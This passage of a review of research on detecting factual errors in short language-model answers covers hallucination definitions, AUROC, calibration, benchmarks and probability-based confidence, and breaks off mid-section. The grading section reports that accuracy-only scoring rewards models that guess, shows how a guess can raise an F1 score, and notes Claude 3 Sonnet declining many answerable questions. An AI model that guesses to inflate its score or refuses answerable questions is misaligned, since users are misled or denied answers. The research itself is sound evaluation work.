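# Detecting factual errors in short answers from language models: the early research and how it led to long-form detection

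## What it means to detect a factual error in a short answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a large amount of text, it can answer a question such as "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" in prose that is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers who study factual error detection look for ways to identify the wrong answers without having a person check every one. From about 2017 to 2024, most of their research dealt with short answers, which are right or wrong as a whole.

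A short-form answer makes one checkable claim in anything from a few words to a sentence or two, such as "Mary Shelley" or "Mary Shelley wrote it". A long-form answer runs to a paragraph or more and makes many claims, some of which may be true and others false. Even a short answer can be hard to check, so people who build question sets choose their questions carefully. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions, each with a "single, indisputable answer". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a broader benchmark, sets similar conditions. Each question must ask for exactly one fact, have one distinct correct answer, and make clear whether the answer is a person, a place or a date. The expected answer is a name, a number or a term rather than a yes or a no, which a model could guess. These conditions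 exclude a good deal of what people ask, such as "Why did the Roman Republic fall?"

Much of the research is also closed-book, meaning that the model receives the question alone, with no passage in which to find the answer.

### Factual errors, unfaithful text and "hallucination"

A factual error is a claim in the output that is false about the world, whatever the cause. An output is unfaithful when it makes a claim that a supplied text does not support. Either fault can occur without the other. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that copies "1988" is faithful to the passage but contains a factual error, while one that corrects the title to "1989" is unfaithful even though it is true.

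Real summaries also contain details that are true but unsupported by the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine summary of a BBC article that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the date. Such correct additions were uncommon, as over 90% of the material that models brought in from outside the articles was erroneous. Unsupported claims in that setting were usually false, so a researcher who treated the two as the same would rarely have been wrong. Closed-book questions come with no source text, so whether an answer is right depends only on the state of the world. Because that state changes, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, defines factuality against world knowledge at a given time.

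Researchers first used the word "hallucination" for fluent output that departed from its source, in tasks such as translation and summarisation. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, research then moved towards question answering, where an answer often rests on world knowledge rather than a given document. In the literature on short answers, the word usually means a plausible output that is false or unsupported.

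Researchers never settled on one meaning of "hallucination". Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to the source was by far the most common standard, only seven papers checked outputs against external knowledge, and the criteria varied most in question answering. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, distinguish hallucination from factual error. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, so a model that accurately reproduces a falsehood from its training data makes a factual error without hallucinating. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) instead ties the term to whichever reference an evaluator has chosen. In its example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes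 is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of the two the evaluator takes as the reference.

### The detection task

A detection experiment uses a question, the model's answer, a label that marks the answer right or wrong, and an error score. The label comes from a marking rule, such as comparing the answer with the wording of a reference answer. The detector scores each answer without using the label, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The experimenter then compares the scores with the labels.

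*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out this task for classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Its simple detector treated a low probability for the network's chosen category as a warning.

A system can also use the score to abstain, which means declining to answer when the estimated risk of error is above a threshold. SimpleQA's marking scheme allows for this by grading each response as correct, incorrect or "not attempted".

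### Token probabilities and sampling

Many detectors start from numbers that a language model computes anyway. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the program picks one token, appends it, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

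$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "Shelley" a probability of 0.9 after "Mary". The answer "Mary Shelley" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Each further token multiplies this probability by a number no greater than one, so longer answers tend to be less probable whether or not they are true.

If the program always takes the most probable token, the same question should yield the same answer each time. Sampling instead picks each token at random according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. Two runs can pick different first tokens, and because every later probability depends on the text so far, they may end in quite different answers. Raising a setting called temperature makes the less probable tokens more likely to be picked. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn,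 Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that a higher temperature made sampled answers more diverse and less often correct.

### What a detector needs access to

Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. Some need only text. They ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies, or they ask a language model to judge the answer. Others need the token probabilities. A third group uses the model's internal activations (also called hidden states), which are the vectors the network computes at each layer for each token. These detectors often use a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors.

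Belikova and Rykov call text-only methods black-box and the other two groups white-box. Black-box methods work on models whose internals are closed, but they may require repeated generation or calls to a judging model. White-box signals may reveal failures that the text does not, but they are often tied to one architecture, one layer or one saved version of a model. Some activation-based methods can be used with closed models by feeding the closed model's output to a second, open model and reading the second model's activations. Belikova and Rykov want researchers to report this explicitly, since the signal then comes from a different network.

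Access can also depend on a company's decisions. When Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's output probabilities, so the researchers built a version of their detector that needed only sampled text.

### Measuring how well a detector ranks: AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when errors are rare. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks misclassified 1.69% of its test images of handwritten digits. A detector that labelled every answer correct would have been about 98% accurate without detecting any errors.

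The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Take six answers:

- three wrong answers, with error scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2
- three right answers, with error scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1

The three wrong and three right answers form nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three right ones, which puts six pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher than only the right one at 0.1, which adds a seventh. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

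The curve in the name shows how the answers a detector flags change as its threshold moves. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags two of the three wrong answers and no right ones. At 0.15, it flags all three wrong answers but also two right ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so researchers can compare two detectors without first choosing a threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also report a measure based on precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. On the digits, their detector had an AUROC of 97% but scored only 48% on the second measure when errors were the target.

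AUROC can also mislead when an experiment pools several answers to each of several questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a 2026 paper, gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a certainty of one. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a certainty of zero. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because the answers all have the same certainty. The score identifies the harder question but can't help choose among answers to the same question.

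### Calibration

AUROC depends only on how scores rank the answers, while calibration is how closely stated or computed probabilities match the frequency with which answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition under which eighty of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The common summary figure is expected calibration error, for which the best possible score is zero. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

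A detector can rank well and be badly calibrated. If we divide all six scores in the example above by ten, the order and the AUROC of 0.78 stay the same. But read as probabilities of error, the new scores average about 4%, when half the answers are wrong. Conversely, a detector that gives all six answers a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this set but ranks no better than chance.

A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared detectors on multiple-choice questions about medical images, and the method that ranked answers best was among the worst calibrated on several models. GPT-4.1-Mini had competitive AUROC but an expected calibration error above 39 percentage points with every method. The wrong answers of Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had an average probability of 86%, but this does not prove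 that the network was miscalibrated. A network that gives every answer a probability of 0.98 and gets 2% of them wrong is perfectly calibrated, even though its wrong answers also have a probability of 0.98. The 86% figure does show that a user can learn little about a single answer from its probability alone.

Whether calibration or ranking matters depends on the use. A doctor who reads a displayed confidence needs calibration, while a system that abstains when a score crosses a threshold needs good ranking. If the ranking is mediocre, the system discards many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which it describes as consistent with the average in the literature. To reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers. That share fell below 5%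 only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

Research on short answers has mostly reported AUROC, partly because calibration is hard to check. Kuhn and colleagues explain that a language model assigns probability to a string of tokens, so checking calibration would require adding up the probabilities of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which is intractable. Many scores, such as a count of differing replies, also aren't probabilities.

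### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how the ideas behind the main detectors differ. In each, someone asks a model one question and samples ten answers to it. The bridge mentioned in these cases is imaginary.

| Case | Question | Ten sampled answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered guess | When did the Calder Street Bridge open? | 1887 (three times), 1901 (twice), 1879, 1883, 1892, 1898, 1906 (once each) | 1894 |
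| Repeated error | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney (ten times) | Canberra |
| Varied wording | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | "Mary Shelley" (four times), "It was Mary Shelley" (three times), "Mary Shelley wrote it" (twice), "The author is Mary Shelley" (once) | Mary Shelley |

The scattered guess is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulation from the repeated error, in which a model is consistently wrong because, for example, its training data contained a common misconception. If the training data did give Sydney as the answer, Bang and colleagues would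 not call the model's answer a hallucination, though it is a factual error by any definition.

The varied wording tests for false alarms. Suppose a crude detector uses the number of different strings among the ten samples as its error score. It gives the scattered guess 7, the repeated error 1 and the varied wording 4. The scattered guess correctly scores higher than the varied wording, which is the right answer, but the repeated error scores lower. Only one of the two pairs of wrong and right answers is in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Taking a hundred samples may not help, because the repeated error still scores 1 if the model keeps answering "Sydney".

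## The question sets the research was built on

To test a detector, researchers need many questions with known answers, and they have mostly taken these from existing sets. People built the oldest sets to test whether a program could find an answer in a text, not to study what language models remember.

| Set | Size | Source of the questions | Expected answer | Original purpose | Use in detection research |
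|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 95,956 questions | 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | A name, number or short phrase | Reading comprehension | Closed-book factual questions |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | About 151,000 questions, 53,775 of them unanswerable | Paid online workers reading Wikipedia paragraphs | Words from the paragraph, or no answer | Reading comprehension with abstention | Questions about a passage |
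| CoQA (2018) | 127,000 questions in 8,000 conversations | Pairs of online workers discussing a passage | Free text, 2.7 words on average | Conversational reading comprehension | Questions about a passage |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Over 300,000 questions | Search-engine queries | A paragraph or short answer from Wikipedia | Question answering for search | Closed-book factual questions |
| TruthfulQA (2021) | 817 questions | The researchers themselves | A sentence | Testing whether models repeat human misconceptions | Closed-book questions that invite a particular error |
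| PopQA (2022) | About 14,000 questions | Templates filled from a database of facts | A name or short phrase | Testing memory for obscure facts | Closed-book questions on obscure subjects |
| HaluEval (2023) | 35,000 samples | Existing tasks and general user queries | A verdict on whether a text is hallucinated | Testing whether models recognise hallucinations | Ready-made errors, or a source of questions |
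| SimpleQA (2024) | 4,326 questions | Adversarial collection against GPT-4 | One indisputable short answer | Measuring short-form factuality | Closed-book questions with abstentions graded separately |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | 1,000 questions | SimpleQA, after filtering | One short answer | Correcting faults in SimpleQA | As for SimpleQA |

### From reading to remembering

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions from trivia websites and then searched Wikipedia and the web for documents containing each answer, about six per question. A program received the question with its documents and had to find the answer in them. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War. The stored answer is *The Guns of Navarone*, and the supporting text is a passage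 on the campaign that mentions the film.

Later researchers used the same questions without the documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) credits Roberts and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a language model with extra training could perform competitively this way. A wrong answer in the original test usually meant that the program had misread or overlooked something, but without the documents it meant that the model lacked the fact or had it wrong. TriviaQA suited the new use because quiz enthusiasts had written its questions for people to answer from memory, and the documents were added later.

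The questions in Natural Questions are queries that people typed into a search engine, and some of them make poor test items. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) describes a sample of 100 queries from the set's unanswerable portion, of which 20% were not questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Researchers who study closed-book question answering generally use a reduced version that keeps only queries with a short answer.

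The questions in SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA are harder to separate from their passages. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid online workers to write questions that a paragraph does not answer, even though it contains a plausible answer. One paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A program can wrongly answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act" when it should abstain. The treaty did have a name, which the paragraph omits, so the question is unanswerable only for a reader limited to that paragraph.

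CoQA questions depend even more on their context. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built *CoQA* from conversations in which one worker asked another about a passage, and a question could be as short as "Who?" or "How many?" Detection researchers therefore tend to give the model the passage along with the question. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and classed SQuAD 2.0 as reading comprehension, CoQA as conversation, and TriviaQA and TruthfulQA as open questions. On CoQA a detector mostly has to catch misreadings of the passage, so a good score may not mean it can also catch errors of memory.

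### Cheap labels and what they cost

When a question has one short answer, a program can mark responses by comparing them with a stored reference. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of such questions built from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a fact linking *Frankenstein* to its author becomes a question about who wrote the book, and the database supplies the accepted answer. The marking program counts a response as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer. With ten models and about 14,000 questions, this produces some 140,000 labels without anyone reading a response. The prompts in LongFact, a later set, call for long answers and have no single stored answer to compare with.

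Labels made by checking answers against a key contain mistakes. Joshi and colleagues read 100 answers that their marking had counted as wrong. In three cases the stored answer was incorrect, and in three more the program had given a valid answer that was missing from the key. Another twelve were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". When a valid answer is labelled wrong, a detector loses credit for correctly treating that answer as safe.

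The choice of questions also affects how often a model errs. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that well-known subjects dominated Natural Questions, and PopQA was meant to correct this. It used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page to measure how well known the subject was. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 on the least-viewed subjects. GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller model, scored 25% and 16%, so GPT-3's advantage came mostly from better-known subjects. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

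The correlation between a subject's popularity and whether GPT-3 answered correctly was roughly 0.4, so some errors are predictable from the question alone. On a set that mixes famous and obscure subjects, a detector can raise its AUROC just by giving higher error scores to questions about obscure ones.

Li and colleagues complain that researchers test most detectors on a narrow range of tasks, and the old test sets are still in use. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on detectors that transfer between models, used seven test sets, four of which were TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, CoQA and HaluEval.

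### Trivia and misconceptions

A model that doesn't know the answer to the TriviaQA question about the commando film should tend to give different wrong answers each time it is asked, because there are many war films to choose from and nothing in the question favours one wrong title over the others. This expectation is based on the form of the question, and it doesn't hold for all factual questions. In PopQA, when a relation had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a question about colour. If a model does that every time it is asked, it repeats the same error.

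In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried to collect questions that lead models to repeat errors people make. They distinguish two reasons a model might give a false answer. It may not have learned enough from its training data, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123. Or the training data may make the false answer likely because people often write it. Lin and colleagues call this second kind of error an imitative falsehood. One of their questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, a common but false belief.

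Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions in TruthfulQA themselves. For the first 437, they sampled several answers from the largest GPT-3 model and discarded any question that it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if they had learned common falsehoods more thoroughly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this could also have happened because their selection favoured questions whose wording happened to confuse the large model.

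In Deng and colleagues' tests, detectors that compare samples did hardly any better on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA. They should do clearly better on TriviaQA if its errors are mostly scattered guesses and TruthfulQA's are mostly repeated. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on TruthfulQA with a small Llama model, and 0.71 and 0.70 with a larger one. One possible reason for the small gap is that newer models no longer repeat TruthfulQA's misconceptions so reliably. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Bang and colleagues warn that fixed test sets can end up in later models' training data. For their own benchmark, they generate new questions from Wikipedia at each evaluation.

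### Natural and constructed errors

The wrong answers in a detection experiment can be natural or constructed. A natural error is one a model makes when asked the question. A constructed error is one that a person or a model writes on purpose.

*HaluEval* (2023) relies largely on constructed errors. It instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers and then filtered the results. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 30,000 generated examples and 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels. *HaluEval* warns that the quality of the generated errors depends on how well ChatGPT followed the instructions.

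Constructed errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared the two using questions that come with a passage. They tested a language model asked to judge each answer and a smaller model trained on labelled examples from each set. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

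| Test set | Type of error | F1 of the untrained judge | F1 of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | Constructed | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | Natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Part of the gap comes from differences between the sets. Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+, and F1 tends to be higher when errors are common. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. TRIVIA+ also has much longer passages, but length can't account for most of the difference, because the trained detector scored only 0.725 even on passages under 1,000 characters.

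Training raised F1 by 0.17 over the untrained judge on HaluEval and by 0.05 on RAGTruth, but on TRIVIA+ the trained detector did slightly worse than the judge. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's constructed errors stood apart from its correct answers, while the natural errors in the other two sets were mixed in with the correct answers. The trained detector had probably learned how ChatGPT writes when told to invent an answer. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* reports that ChatGPT recognised HaluEval's question-answering errors with an accuracy of only 62.59%, so the errors were evidently not obvious to a model that had not been trained on them.

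Rajpurkar and colleagues had found the same problem with unanswerable questions in 2018. They compared the questions their workers wrote with two kinds that a program generated, one by pairing questions with the wrong paragraphs and the other by swapping names, numbers and antonyms. The best system scored at least 15 points higher on each kind of generated question than on the workers' questions.

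Constructed errors can also make a detector that uses the model's own probabilities look more accurate than it is. Suppose an experimenter writes "Sydney" as a wrong answer to the question about Australia's capital. A model that would have answered "Canberra" gives "Sydney" a low probability, so a detector that flags improbable answers catches the error. A model that repeatedly answers "Sydney" gives it a high probability, so the same detector misses the error. The detector's success on answers the model would not have given therefore doesn't show that it can catch the model's own errors. Sets of true and false statements written to train probes carry a similar risk.

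A score "on HaluEval" can therefore mean different things. Chen and colleagues tested whether detectors could find the ready-made hallucinations, whereas Deng and colleagues had models answer the questions and labelled the new answers. Bang and colleagues describe a successor, HaluEval 2.0, which has 8,770 questions and measures false statements in models' responses.

Using natural errors does not remove every shortcut. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) point out that a detector trained on answers from a few models may learn patterns specific to those models. In *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition on Arabic question answering, they tested this by leaving some models out of the training data. The best AUROC was 0.767 on answers from unseen models, against 0.772 when only the questions were new. The two scores came from different teams and different test sets, so the comparison is rough,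 but it does not suggest a large loss. Both scores suggest that natural errors remain hard to detect, though the organisers barred systems from looking anything up and limited them to models of 13 billion parameters.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and co-authors argued in 2025 that this rewards guessing. If a model has a one in ten chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. A guess can never lower the score, so developers who select models by accuracy tend to favour those that guess.

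A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the guess must be more than 75% likely to be right.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give false answers. On Bang and colleagues' short questions from Wikipedia, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 19.0% correctly and Qwen2.5-14B 18.4%. But Claude declined 57% of the questions and answered about 24% wrongly, while Qwen declined 16% and answered about 66% wrongly, almost three times as many. Claude's refusals were also a shortcoming, since Bang and colleagues chose questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data.

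Grading can also reward models for not answering. In SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score 48.9 out of 100. The best system in 2018 scored 66.3. Under TruthfulQA's rules, a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be graded perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether answers were informative, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative.

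Detection researchers also have to decide how to treat abstentions. Deng and colleagues label an explicit "I don't know" as truthful, while Li and colleagues exclude it from the test. A detector can get different scores under the two rules even if the model's responses are identical.

SimpleQA's three grades separate abstentions from wrong answers. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those it isn't confident about. They collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses to keep the test difficult for later models.

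*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found incorrect labels, redundant questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original set. It removed duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which left 1,000 questions. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the new set, with an F1 of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. Both models are now over a year old.

F1 has a different meaning here from the one in the detection experiments. It combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. For $n$ questions, of which the model attempts $m$ and gets $c$ right, it is

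$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n + m}$$

A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest scores 80/140, or about 57 out of 100. One that attempts all 100 and gets 40 right scores 40, although both have the same accuracy.

The measure discourages wild guesses but still rewards some that are probably wrong. One more attempt, with a probability $p$ of being right, changes the expected score to $2(c+p)/(n+m+1)$. This is higher than the current score whenever $p$ is greater than $c/(n+m)$, which is half the current score. For a model at 55.6, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 28% chance of being right.

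## Answer probability as a sign of error

A system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong must estimate how likely an error is. The most convenient estimate comes from the probability the model gives its own answer. Researchers tried this first on classifiers, then on programs that pick an answer out of a passage, and later on models that write answers freely.

### Confidence in classifiers

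The last layer of a classifier produces one number, or logit, for each category. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence. Besides the handwritten digits, they tested this measure on colour photographs, where it had an AUROC of 93% with ten categories and 87% with a hundred. On text, the AUROC ranged from 82% for judging whether film reviews were favourable to 96% for labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles.

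These probabilities ranked answers well but were misleading as estimates of the chance that an answer was correct. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, it gave the digit it predicted an average probability of 91%.

Guo and colleagues found that this overconfidence had grown as networks improved. On the same hundred-category photographs, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an expected calibration error of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a more accurate 110-layer network. They attribute the increase to training, which rewards giving the right category a high probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by pushing those probabilities closer to one.

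Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above one brings the probabilities closer together without changing which category is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues chose $T$ using labelled examples kept out of training, and the 110-layer network's calibration error fell to 1.3%. The method relies on later inputs resembling those examples.

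Large networks are not always overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated and attributed much of the difference in calibration between models to architecture.

### Deciding when to abstain

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied what happens when users ask questions unlike those in the training data. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in the passages of SQuAD 1.1. Every question in this dataset, the predecessor of SQuAD 2.0, has an answer. For each question, the model assigned a probability to every stretch of text in the passage. The simplest policy was to answer only when the highest of these probabilities exceeded a threshold.

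Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Every question came with a passage. As an alternative to the simple policy, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a second program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model had not seen and 1,600 questions from one of the other five sets. The non-SQuAD test questions always came from a different set than the non-SQuAD training questions, and the results are averages over all 20 pairings of training and test sets.

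They measured coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping a given accuracy on those it does answer.

| Basis for answering or abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, with the second set added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
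| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Even a perfect ranking could reach at most about 75% coverage at 80% accuracy, because the model answered only about 60% of the mixed questions correctly (60 is 80% of 75). The best calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between the simple policy and that limit. Averaging the model's probabilities over 30 runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each, raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 57.5% without a calibrator, but took 30 times as much computation.

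The simple policy did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the test. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% elsewhere. A single threshold therefore let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions. When all the questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage. Part of its gain probably came from telling the sources apart, since coverage fell to 51.7% without passage length, which varies widely between sources. But it depended far more on the probabilities, since coverage fell to 24.6% without them.

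Some of the remaining errors were faults in the marking. Kamath and colleagues read 100 answers from a test on TriviaQA that had been marked wrong but in which the calibrator had high confidence. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative or a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the reference.

Neither policy was good at recognising SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. The calibrator scored only about five points more than a program that always abstains. The probabilities of all the stretches of text in a passage add up to one, so a high value means only that one stretch fits the question better than the rest, which can happen even if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

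### Calibration in generative models

BERT could only point to words in a passage. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of models that generate text match how often their answers are right, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They tested three such models, T5, BART and GPT-2, but did not let them answer freely. Each model scored a list of candidate answers, which came either from a multiple-choice question or from likely phrases in a passage. The confidence in the top candidate $\hat{s}$ was its share of the probability given to the whole list $I(x)$:

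$$P_N(\hat{s} \mid x) = \frac{p(\hat{s} \mid x)}{\sum_{s' \in I(x)} p(s' \mid x)}$$

Most of the experiments used UnifiedQA, a three-billion-parameter version of T5 trained further on question answering. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability that rounded to 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", one that rounded to 0.00.

Jiang and colleagues tried four fixes:

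- further training to widen the gap between the right candidate and the wrong ones
- temperature scaling
- adding a few sentences from a relevant Wikipedia article to the question
- rewording each candidate several ways and adding up the probabilities

The table gives the expected calibration error before and after they combined the fixes. They left out the further training for questions about passages.

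| Questions | Accuracy before | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 76.9% | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| Harder multiple choice | 43.7% | 22.2% | 7.9% |
| Finding a phrase in a passage | 40.1% | 11.4% | 10.4% |

Jiang and colleagues counted every candidate, while Guo and colleagues counted only the chosen category, so their errors are not directly comparable. On the harder questions, further training reduced the error to 14.4%, and temperature scaling then reduced it to 7.5%, slightly lower than with all four fixes together. Accuracy hardly changed. The fixes did little for questions about passages, where a program had picked the candidates. Jiang and colleagues suspected that such candidates are harder to calibrate than options written by people.

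Larger models were better calibrated, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues had seen in image networks. Increasing UnifiedQA from three billion to 11 billion parameters reduced its calibration error, before any fixes, from 9.5% to 6.7% on the ordinary multiple-choice questions and from 22.2% to 17.5% on the harder ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found the same trend in later models, whose probabilities were well calibrated when the question listed the options explicitly. Including a few worked examples in the prompt also improved calibration, although further training on human feedback can worsen it. The "emphatic no" therefore applies to the models of 2020 rather than to language models in general.

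Jiang and colleagues had also considered questions with free-form answers but reported no results for them. They found it hard to mark these answers reliably because a right answer can be paraphrased. Paraphrases also make answer probabilities harder to use as a sign of error.

### Scoring a freely written answer

With free-form answers there is no list of candidates to compare, so researchers work with the probability of the whole string. They usually take its logarithm, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

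$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The length-normalised version is the average per token:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Both are scores for one answer. Predictive entropy instead measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible answers to the question:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x) \log p(s \mid x)$$

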